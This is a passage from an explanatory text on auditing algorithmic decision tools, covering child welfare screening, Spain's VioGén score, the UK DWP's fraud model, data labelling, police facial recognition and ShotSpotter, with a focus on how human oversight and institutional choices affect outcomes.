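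A technical fault then made the database return zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues study errors that an ethics board would not have allowed them to introduce deliberately. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not investigating the case, and 43% of the labels applied by mistake, so in the terms used above, *a* was greater than *b*. They were better still at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of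 the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had judged well.

A worker who ignored the scores entirely would produce a similar pattern, because she would be responding to the family's records, not the faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the share investigated among cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Workers had evidently begun to use the tool, though they did not always follow its recommendations.

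In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have calculated. Workers noticed when the software had misread a family's records, but this does not show that they would notice a correctly calculated score that was misleading about the family.

The workers were also unusually well placed to catch the tool's errors. They had the details of the call and could open the original records, where the information was correct. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault, or persuaded them that they no longer needed to look at the records themselves.

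*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions at the same hotline and interviews with the workers. It estimates that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers reduced the gap to 9 points, partly by considering the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations. An audit of the tool alone would have reported the 20-point gap, which is hypothetical because the county did not let the tool decide by itself.

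De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. This is compatible with the later result because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. An auditor who reports that overseers "reduced bias" needs to specify the comparison.

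### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

Eticas, the organisation behind the Barcelona audit, published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* in 2022 with a foundation that supports survivors of abuse. The auditors had no access to the software or its data, so they used public statistics and documents and interviewed women who had been through the process. They reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95% of cases, and concluded that a system meant to support officers' judgement was largely making the decision.

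An override rate of 5% is consistent with that conclusion but cannot prove it. If the software were right 95% of the time, an officer who made no mistakes would also change 5% of the scores. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditors would have needed to know what later happened to women whose risk level the officers raised and to similar women whose level they left unchanged.

In the interviews, women described answering the questions in distress soon after an attack, sometimes without understanding how much depended on the answers. The officer who writes down those answers influences the score before it is calculated. If the officer misunderstands an answer and then accepts the resulting score, the officer's review repeats the earlier mistake. An override rate would not capture these problems with the answers.

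### Whether oversight rules protect people or the tool

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight, though none of these defines "meaningful". Green's first objection is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require.

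His second objection builds on it. An agency that would not let a flawed algorithm decide alone can still adopt it by promising that a person will check the results. If the person cannot correct the flaws, the promise makes the algorithm more acceptable but no safer. Green thinks an agency should instead improve an algorithm it does not trust, or stop using it.

He applies this to the *Loomis* ruling, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to let it determine a sentence. The court wanted the benefits of the score without letting it make a difference, but the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it may only confirm the sentence a judge would have chosen anyway, it serves no purpose.

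Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had seemed to show that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

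An audit that includes overseers can itself create a crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. If the auditor reports only that caseworkers missed 60% of the tool's mistakes, the agency can discipline the caseworkers. Adding that they had four minutes per case and could not see the tool's inputs makes the finding about how the agency set up their work. This is a good reason to record overseers' working conditions as carefully as their errors.

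Green's evidence is open to challenge. Many of the experiments he cites compare a person using a tool with the tool alone, but a person who does worse than the tool may still do better than a colleague working without it. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, and he acknowledges that an evaluation in Allegheny County found staff overriding many errors. The later Wisconsin results show that a judge can be more accurate than the score. The conclusion that people are generally bad overseers is therefore too strong, but these results don't support the assumption in many policies that people generally oversee algorithms well.

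Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may also be there to justify a decision, to treat someone with dignity or to slow the process down. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and provide what it requires. A caseworker who explains a refusal and listens to the answer may be doing something valuable even if she never overrides the tool. But an agency that relies on this argument can no longer present her as protection against the tool's errors.

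Green would keep the overseers but require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval. This would require studies like those in Allegheny and Wisconsin before a tool was in general use.

### A fraud check on UK benefit advances

In the UK, human review of requests for Universal Credit advances avoids one of the usual problems with oversight but creates another. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that look fraudulent. A member of staff then reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

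DWP does not tell staff that the model has referred a request or show them its risk rating. It also mixes in a control group that includes requests the model rated low-risk. Caseworkers therefore cannot defer to a score, which protects against automation bias better than a warning in a training manual.

The blinding is incomplete. If most of the cases in the queue are high-risk, staff can reasonably expect the next one to be suspicious, and DWP has not published how many control cases it includes. Blinding also prevents DWP's staff from spotting a pattern in the model's mistakes, although they can reach an independent view of a claim. Workers in Allegheny County could compare the score with the records and notice that something was wrong with it.

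DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July 2025, covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups' requests and how often staff refused the requests it had referred. Multiplying the two ratios, as with successive stages of hiring, gives how often a group's requests were both referred and refused, relative to the comparison group. DWP does not report this figure.

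| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused once referred | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

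Staff reduced the disparity for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but staff approved more of their requests, which lowered the final ratio to about 1.6. Staff refused almost the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so human review left that disparity nearly unchanged, at about 2.2.

The staff and the model may both have treated non-UK nationals fairly. If fraudulent requests really were 2.2 times as common in that group, an accurate model and careful staff would produce these figures. DWP adds that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a group's figures may include people who do not belong to it.

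DWP's way of reading the ratios is questionable. It counts the result as "good" when both ratios fall on the same side of 1, and as a reason to look further when they do not. Couples pass this test because 0.83 and 0.24 are both below 1. Yet a ratio of 0.24 means that staff refused referred couples at about a quarter of the rate for referred single claimants. If refusals are a reliable guide to fraud, the model was referring couples on much weaker grounds. By the same reasoning, the 0.97 for non-UK nationals is reassuring about the model's precision, although DWP lists it among the inconsistencies. Average refusal rates are only a rough guide to how a model treats borderline cases, but they are a better guide than whether the two ratios fall on the same side of 1.

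### When a refusal counts as proof

All of these interpretations depend on refusals reliably indicating fraud. The statistical annex to DWP's assessment counts every referred request that staff refuse as a "correct" referral, while the main text describes human review as the "ultimate safeguard" against unfair treatment by the model. DWP therefore uses the same decision to protect claimants from the model's errors and to judge whether the model made any. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a genuine claimant, the safeguard has failed, but DWP still counts the referral as correct.

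Staff errors could hide a large difference in the model's precision between groups. Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests from each of two groups. In Group A, 200 are fraudulent. Staff refuse all of these and wrongly refuse 10% of the 800 genuine ones, for a total of 280 refusals. In Group B, only 100 are fraudulent. Staff refuse all of these too, but they wrongly refuse 20% of the 900 genuine ones, perhaps because the claimants have foreign documents that are harder to check. The total is again 280. The ratio of refusals is 1.00, so the model looks equally precise for both groups, although it was right twice as often about Group A.

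The same decisions may also affect what the model learns. DWP's later transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the model's target variable is based on "historic Advances outcome data". If those outcomes include past refusals by staff, and staff refused certain people too readily, the model would learn to refer more of them. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that MPs had raised the concern that a model could absorb human biases from historical data. Blinding does not prevent this, since a caseworker can be biased without knowing that a model exists.

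DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than a random sample, but it uses staff decisions to identify the fraud in both, so the control group does not remove the circularity by itself. The annex says that the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant that half of the sample was high-risk, the figure could not exceed 2. The phrase presumably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each, so that the control group resembles requests as a whole.

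Even then, a ratio is little help in estimating how many people the model wrongly refers. The same ratio would result if staff refused 2% of the sample and about 6% of the requests that the model refers, paying the other 94%, or if they refused 20% of the sample and 58% of the referred requests. The assessment gives only ratios between groups, and DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders cannot calculate the override rate, let alone officer precision.

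DWP could use its existing arrangements to test its staff by publishing refusal rates by nationality among the low-risk controls. If staff refused non-UK nationals more often in that group too, DWP would have a reason to examine their decisions. For a more direct test, it could give a sample of refused requests to experienced investigators who did not know the first decision, and count how many they would have paid.

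No such independent measure seems to exist for advances. The department's most senior official wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It infers the level from its wider fraud statistics.

### The department's reasoning and its critics

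DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It has a duty to protect public money, and it considers the alternatives worse, because paying every request unchecked would invite fraud and asking everyone for evidence would burden all claimants. Before it adopted its newer controls, it made everyone attend an appointment. If staff refuse a request, the claimant can apply again, and the main claim continues separately. When staff approve a referred request, the median delay is one day. The department also accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and promised to retrain it.

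A median delay of one day means the typical claimant waits only briefly, but up to half of the delays could be longer, and delay is not the only burden. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, noted that the groups referred too often were also more likely to have to supply extra evidence (NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*). The ratio of 1.62 for people aged 55 to 65 excludes those whom staff investigated and then paid. If staff refused 30% of referred requests from people aged 35 to 44, they would refuse about 17% of those from people aged 55 to 65, and the older group would be about 3.3 times as likely to be reviewed and then paid. Human review reduces wrongful refusals for this group, but more of its genuine claimants have to go through a check first.

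Critics have also asked whether the benefits justify this. Schofield put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff refused. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small return raised questions about proportionality (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department did not say whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with indirectly preventing much more fraud, which may be true but is not a reason to keep this particular control.

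Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. It requires a response rate of 70%, and too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. That rule is statistically sound, but it leaves open whether the models discriminate on other characteristics. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch demands that DWP pause any model with unexplained disparities.

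Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, dated February 2024, did not cover automation bias. DWP did not answer the magazine's questions about this. The blinding described in 2025 partly addresses that criticism, but DWP has published no test of how well it works.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK, accepted the department's assurances and closed its inquiry in August 2026 after a site visit and a review of classified information. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality, the simplest explanation for the ratio of 2.27. A model can still produce such a disparity from other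 details that differ between groups, such as how long someone has lived at an address. The authority's published summary also does not discuss how staff decide.

The published ratios describe the model before the promised retraining. In October 2026 an MP asked for more recent figures on the number of claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, the proportion staff had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the rates. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with the assurance that staff would make every decision.

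## Labour and institutional choices behind the tool

Many people contribute to a score before a caseworker or judge sees it. Annotators label the examples that the software learns from. Clerks type in records and merge duplicates, and interviewers question the person the tool will score. On social media, moderators decide which posts stay up, and their decisions can become training data for automatic filters. Managers decide where to use the software, how confident it must be before it raises an alert, and what happens when it is wrong. An auditor who tests the finished tool sees at most the combined effect of these decisions, and cannot tell who made them or why.

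### Labels, records and interviews

A hypothetical firm wants software to tell gunfire from fireworks. It pays annotators two cents for each sound clip they label. Someone who spends ten seconds on each clip earns $7.20 an hour, while someone who replays clips and spends thirty seconds on each earns $2.40, so most people work fast. The firm instructs them to mark doubtful clips as gunfire, because missing a shooting is worse than a false alarm. Given 500 clips of gunfire and 500 of fireworks, the annotators label all the gunfire correctly but also mark 100 of the fireworks clips as gunfire.

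If the firm tests its software against labels from the same annotators, a program that copies them exactly scores 100%, although it mistakes a fifth of the fireworks for gunfire, while a program that recognised every sound correctly would score only 90%. To find the problem, an auditor needs recordings of sounds whose cause somebody knows independently, or at least new labels from people with more time and different instructions. ORCAA's audit of HireVue had a similar weakness, because it evaluated the video models by their agreement with human raters.

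Random labelling mistakes by tired annotators do little harm if the software learns from enough clips, because it can still find the right pattern. An instruction or a pay rate that pushes everyone towards the same wrong answer does more damage, because the software learns the error too. The rule about doubtful clips may be sensible, but it treats one kind of mistake as worse than the other, and the police department that buys the software may never see the labelling manual.

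Interviewers and clerks affect individual cases in the same way. Geiger and colleagues report that defendants interviewed for a COMPAS risk score answer questions about boredom, how other people see them, and how many of their friends have been arrested. An interviewer who rushes or rephrases a question may get a different answer from the same person, and the formula treats both answers as equally reliable. The vendor also chooses which past defendants to compare each new one with, and charges extra for a comparison with more recent, local cases. A county's budget can therefore affect a defendant's score. An auditor could measure the interviewers' influence by having two of them question the same defendants separately, but not by running the formula twice on one set of answers.

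### Rating the firms that label data

Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, assesses this kind of labour by rating employers. It gives companies up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Researchers draw on public documents, workers' accounts and evidence from managers, and award a point only if they find evidence that the company meets the standard. In 2023 Fairwork published a rating of Sama, a data-labelling firm with annotators in East Africa.

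A rating out of ten describes the employer rather than the labels its workers produce. A firm could pay well and still issue instructions that produce biased data, and a vendor may buy labels from several firms at once. The rating is still useful to an auditor, because workers can describe quotas and unpaid hours that no test of the software would detect. If a firm refuses to pay for answers its reviewers reject and allows no appeal, annotators have a reason to guess what the reviewers want, even when they think the reviewers are wrong. Fair treatment of annotators also matters in its own right.

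### Moderators and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a legal basis for examining moderation staff. Very large platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit every year. Under Article 42, they must also report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and what qualifications, training and support those people have. The auditor must check compliance with this duty along with the others.

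Critics have so far concentrated on duties that do not concern moderators. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors had assessed three sets of rules in the first-round audit reports that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok published in late 2024. The rules cover the transparency of recommendations, advertising to minors and advertising that uses sensitive data.

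The auditors followed a general assurance standard rooted in financial auditing. They inspected records, watched procedures, questioned managers, sought confirmation from third parties and repeated some procedures themselves. Solarova and colleagues found that different auditors tested the same requirements inconsistently and with little technical depth. Confirming that a control exists is also weak evidence that it works. They cite earlier research which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok provides explanations would have passed it.

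Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the platform shows them. This would test recommendations better than the old methods of inspecting records, watching people work and asking questions. The old methods are still better for examining staffing, provided the auditor questions moderators as well as managers. A simulated user might find that a threatening post in Slovak stayed up for a week, but only someone with access to the rota could find out that no moderator who reads Slovak was at work.

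An auditor needs to know the moderators' workload as well as their number. If ten moderators each work six hours a day and together review 7,200 posts, they have 30 seconds per post. If reports double before an election, they have 15 seconds, but the platform's staffing figures stay the same. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, so the doubts critics raised about the independence of commissioned hiring audits apply here.

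### The Cambridge audit of police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face with a list of known faces. Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Retrospective systems search a database for a face from earlier footage. The database usually holds custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Officers can also photograph someone with a phone and run a search on the spot.

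Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, a report from the University of Cambridge, assessed three trials by British police. The audit consists of 41 yes-or-no questions in four groups:

- **Legal standards:** who can be on the watchlist, whether the police have shown that the technology is necessary, and how they protect data, equality and the right to protest.
- **Technical reliability:** whether the police tested the software for bias, excluded poor images and set standards for accuracy in advance.
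- **Human decision-making:** how well officers review matches, what training they receive, and what redress is open to people who suffer harm.
- **Expertise and oversight:** whether an independent ethics committee, outside experts and affected communities can influence the project.

Only five of the questions concern technical reliability. The table gives the number of "yes" answers for each trial.

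| Group | Questions | South Wales Police, live (2017–19) | Metropolitan Police, live (2016–19) | South Wales Police, phones (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 19 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Members of the force made up 63% of attendees at meetings of the ethics committee that was supposed to oversee the trial. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful, partly because the force had no clear guidance on where it could use the cameras or whom it could put on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police in London published no demographic breakdown of the arrests from its ten trials, so outsiders could not check for racial profiling.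 In all three trials, people the police wrongly stopped had no clear redress beyond the usual complaints procedure and the courts.

In the phone trial, the software returned the match as its top result every time. But the force searched all its custody images, however minor the offence, including photographs of people who had been arrested but not convicted. According to Radiya-Dixit, the force could not lawfully keep those photographs. An accuracy test would have counted a correct match with one of them as a success.

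The low totals partly reflect secrecy. The audit relies on public information and scores an unknown answer as "no". The Metropolitan Police, for example, had evaluated its software for bias internally but lost the point because it did not publish the results. All questions carry equal weight, so providing documents in immigrants' languages counts for as much as performing equally well across demographic groups. A force could improve its score by opening its records, but Radiya-Dixit, who supports a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces, holds that even a high score should not count as approval.

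### Why the place of use changes the result

Police forces often report the false positive rate, the share of all the people scanned whom the software wrongly matches. Radiya-Dixit explains that this figure can mislead because it can be low even when most matches are wrong. If a camera scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong, the false positive rate is only 0.07%. In the live trials, just 24% of the software's matches in South Wales and 19% in London were correct. Officers rejected many of the wrong matches, but only 69% of those that remained in South Wales and 36% in London were correct.

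The share of correct matches also depends on where the police put the camera. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 2,000 people who are not on the watchlist and correctly flags 80% of those who are. At a station where 10 of 10,000 passers-by are on the list, it will produce about five wrong matches and eight correct ones. On a shopping street where only one of 10,000 is on the list, the same software with the same threshold will produce about five wrong matches but, on average, fewer than one correct match.

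Police facial recognition has had widely varying results in London. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced only one false match, which is almost perfect judged by false positives alone, but no arrests directly from the technology. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months. Different equipment or hours of use may explain some of the difference in arrests, but the choice of place and watchlist probably matters too. The Home Office also reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% on the previous year, but it gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the cameras may not have caused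 the fall.

### The case for laboratory tests

Police have good reasons to rely on laboratory accuracy tests. The testers know who is in every photograph, so they can count the people the software misses as well as those it wrongly matches. On the street, nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised unless the police have planted volunteers in the crowd. Laboratory testers can also include enough people from each demographic group to compare error rates reliably. Many forces use the same software, so they can all use the results of one good test.

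The most recent official test to find a serious problem was of the facial recognition algorithm that forces across the UK use to search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, ran the test. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the test database. But "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that at certain settings false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. Police could hardly have measured this from their own cases, because they often never learn who was in the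 photograph.

The laboratory's photographs still have to resemble the ones police use. Radiya-Dixit criticised the Metropolitan Police for citing a favourable American evaluation that used standardised, high-quality images, even though the force's cameras captured people walking past in poor conditions.

### Who chose the threshold

The software reports a possible match when the similarity score reaches a set threshold. A laboratory can measure bias at each threshold, but the police decide which one to use. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council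 reversed the decision the following month.

The published figures do not show whether the matches lost at the higher threshold included many real suspects or were mostly of the wrong people. In Scotland, 81 of 4,006 searches, about 2%, produced a positive match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If searches elsewhere succeeded at a similar rate, even the stricter setting would have returned possible matches about seven times as often as police confirmed one. The comparison is rough because the Scottish total includes searches of a separate database of child abuse images, and officers may not have recorded every success.

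The Scottish figure is compatible with the laboratory's 99% because the Scottish review counted how often a search helped, while the laboratory measured how well the algorithm searches. The 99% applies only when the right person is in the database, and many real suspects are missing from it or appear only in a blurred image.

Forces could keep the lower threshold more easily because few outsiders knew about it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had previously told it about the bias, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO says it wants forces to test routinely for discrimination caused by the make-up of the watchlist, as well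 as by the technology and its training data.

### Human checks and the new British rules

The police argue that a biased algorithm need not produce biased policing. According to the Home Office, a trained operator and then an investigating officer examine each possible match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to police chiefs' documents. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and it does not cover people whom officers questioned and then released.

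An inspection in 2026 found weaknesses in these checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the inspectors' report. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted on a match without making enough further enquiries. Users had uploaded blurred photographs and images with several faces in them, and forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. The inspectors said officers relied too heavily on matches in only a small number of cases. A laboratory test would not reveal any of these problems, because it uses suitable photographs and involves no investigators.

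Supporters also point to results. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a retrospective search identified him. Gikay (2026), in a response to a government consultation, argues that a ban would have prevented over 900 arrests in one year and two independent studies of bias. The loss of those studies is the stronger objection to a ban, since regulators learned about some of the faults only because police were using the software. This objection has less force against a wider audit, which would produce more such evidence.

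The factsheet also states that police use intelligence to target every live deployment. But Computer Weekly reports that senior officers told Parliament in December 2023 that two forces chose watchlist images by the category of crime attached to each photograph, without assessing the threat each person posed.

In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law covering some of these choices. The law would let police use facial recognition only if they believed that wanted people might be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias, and a new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office has also tested a replacement algorithm for retrospective searches and found it highly accurate and unbiased. Forces can introduce it from 2027, which suggests they will keep using the biased one until then.

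The plans cover much more than accuracy, but the announcement mentions no new redress for people whom the police wrongly stop. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether a particular use works, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He had seen police forces run live deployments in different ways, which a single national test of the software could not have detected.

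### The people who listen to ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter's gunshot detection system depends on hidden labour and institutional choices. Its microphones pick up loud bangs, and software estimates where each came from and how likely it is to be gunfire. Company employees then listen to the recording, study the sound wave and decide whether to alert the police. The process usually takes less than a minute, according to Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, which ShotSpotter commissioned. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation that campaigns against the system, reports in its *Research Findings* that the company has fought in court to keep its instructions to these reviewers secret.

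The confidential, code-only review that ShotSpotter offered the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) therefore left out the last human decision before each alert. Geiger and colleagues explain that the company wanted to reassure the public about "the narrow focus of these microphones", including its claim that they do not store conversations. Source code could help to check that claim, but it could not show how often reviewers mistake a firework for a gun, or why a city put the microphones in some neighbourhoods and not others. The ACLU's analyst recommended an audit of the whole system.

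The MacArthur Justice Center instead obtained Chicago's records of what happened after the police received an alert. From July 2019 to April 2021, 89% of responses ended with no report of a gun crime and 86% with no report of any crime. That amounted to about 40,000 fruitless deployments, according to the center's *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* (2022).

### Whether a missing report means there was no gunshot

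Edgeworth Analytics replied that these records cannot show whether anyone fired a gun. Officers enter a code when they finish at the scene, and nobody updates it later, though a wounded person may already have left for hospital or a resident may find a bullet hole the next morning. Edgeworth found that 51% of emergency calls reporting that someone had been shot also ended without a code for a gun crime, and few people would conclude that half of those callers were wrong.

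The reply is right that a missing report does not prove there was no gunfire, so the 86% figure is not an error rate. But the reply doesn't establish that the alerts were accurate either. If the records also missed 51% of real gun crimes after alerts, about 22% of alerts would have involved gun crime instead of 11%. The records could have missed a larger share, because a shot that hits nobody leaves less evidence. For 97% of alerts to be correct, as the company claims, police would have to have recorded a gun crime after only about one in nine real shootings. This is possible, but the company would need evidence for it.

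The 97% figure and its critics' figure both treat missing reports as evidence, so they can err in opposite directions. The campaigners assume that there was no crime if the police filed no crime report. The MacArthur Justice Center points out that the company counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports an error, and says that Chicago's police never report one when they find nothing. Edgeworth found that the accuracy figure varied little between departments that reported errors often and those that seldom did. This supports the figure only if the departments that reported more errors could recognise a false alert, and an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot. Geiger and colleagues note that one city's contract guaranteed only 80%.

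They also observe that the company could give the same reply to any outside audit, because outsiders would need to watch every street to prove that nobody had fired a gun. The company and the police could run a much better test by setting off fireworks and safely firing guns at recorded times and places, without telling the reviewers, and counting the mistakes. The MacArthur Justice Center says the company has never published such a study.

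Comparing alerts with emergency calls about gunfire avoids part of the problem, because officers use the same codes for both and the same gaps affect both. A 2020 St. Louis study cited by the MacArthur Justice Center found that residents' calls were more than seven times as efficient as alerts at uncovering crime. People may be more likely to call when someone is hurt, so the comparison probably favours calls, but a difference that large is hard to explain by incomplete records alone.

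### What the alerts did to policing

Even when an alert correctly identifies gunfire, a response that finds nothing uses up police time and brings officers into a neighbourhood expecting an armed suspect. Chicago's Inspector General linked more than 2,400 stop-and-frisks to alerts over about 17 months. The MacArthur Justice Center reports that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as an additional reason to stop or search people there, which a perfectly accurate microphone would not prevent.

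These effects fell on the districts that had sensors, where most residents are Black or Latino. Edgeworth Analytics defends the choice of location by showing that these 12 districts had the most homicides. That is a reasonable ground for putting sensors there. It also means the people most at risk from gun violence bore all the unnecessary deployments, so the benefit to them needed to be real.

The evidence on ShotSpotter's benefits is mixed. *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (Chicago Justice Project, 2024) reports a peer-reviewed study in which the system improved response times and helped police find victims and evidence, but did not deliver the reduction in gun violence that the company had promised. *Chicago After Shotspotter* (UChicago Justice Project) found that after Chicago ended its contract in September 2024, police response times fell by an average of 2.36 minutes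 in areas that had sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. These findings can both be true if alerts brought officers to shootings sooner but kept them from other emergencies. An auditor who timed only the responses to gunfire would miss the delays to other calls. The areas with sensors also differed from the rest of the city in other ways, so the end of the contract may not explain the whole improvement.

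Cities are still making decisions based on similar evidence. On 2 December 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8–1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival system (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). Two research reviews published that year had found no consistent benefit from gunshot detection, though they mostly examined other products. Phoenix police said their own evaluation found that response times fell from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors. A commander said crime had also fallen there, but that too many things had changed to credit the sensors.

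## Whether the decision should be made this way at all

Even perfect figures on response times could not have settled whether Phoenix should listen for gunshots in some of its neighbourhoods at all. Disputes about algorithms often mix this kind of question with questions about performance. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give an invented example that helps to separate them. The state of West Dakota abolishes its minimum driving age of 16. Anyone who passes the driving test can have a licence, provided that a statistical model rates them as unlikely to have an accident in the next year. An auditor could ask four questions about the model:

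1. Is it accurate? Do the people it rates as risky have more accidents?
2. Is it fair between groups? Does it refuse or misjudge some groups more often than others?
3. Is it a valid basis for this decision? Does the score measure dangerous driving, and does refusing licences on this basis make the roads safer?
4. Is the state entitled to decide this way? May it refuse a good driver because similar people have crashed?

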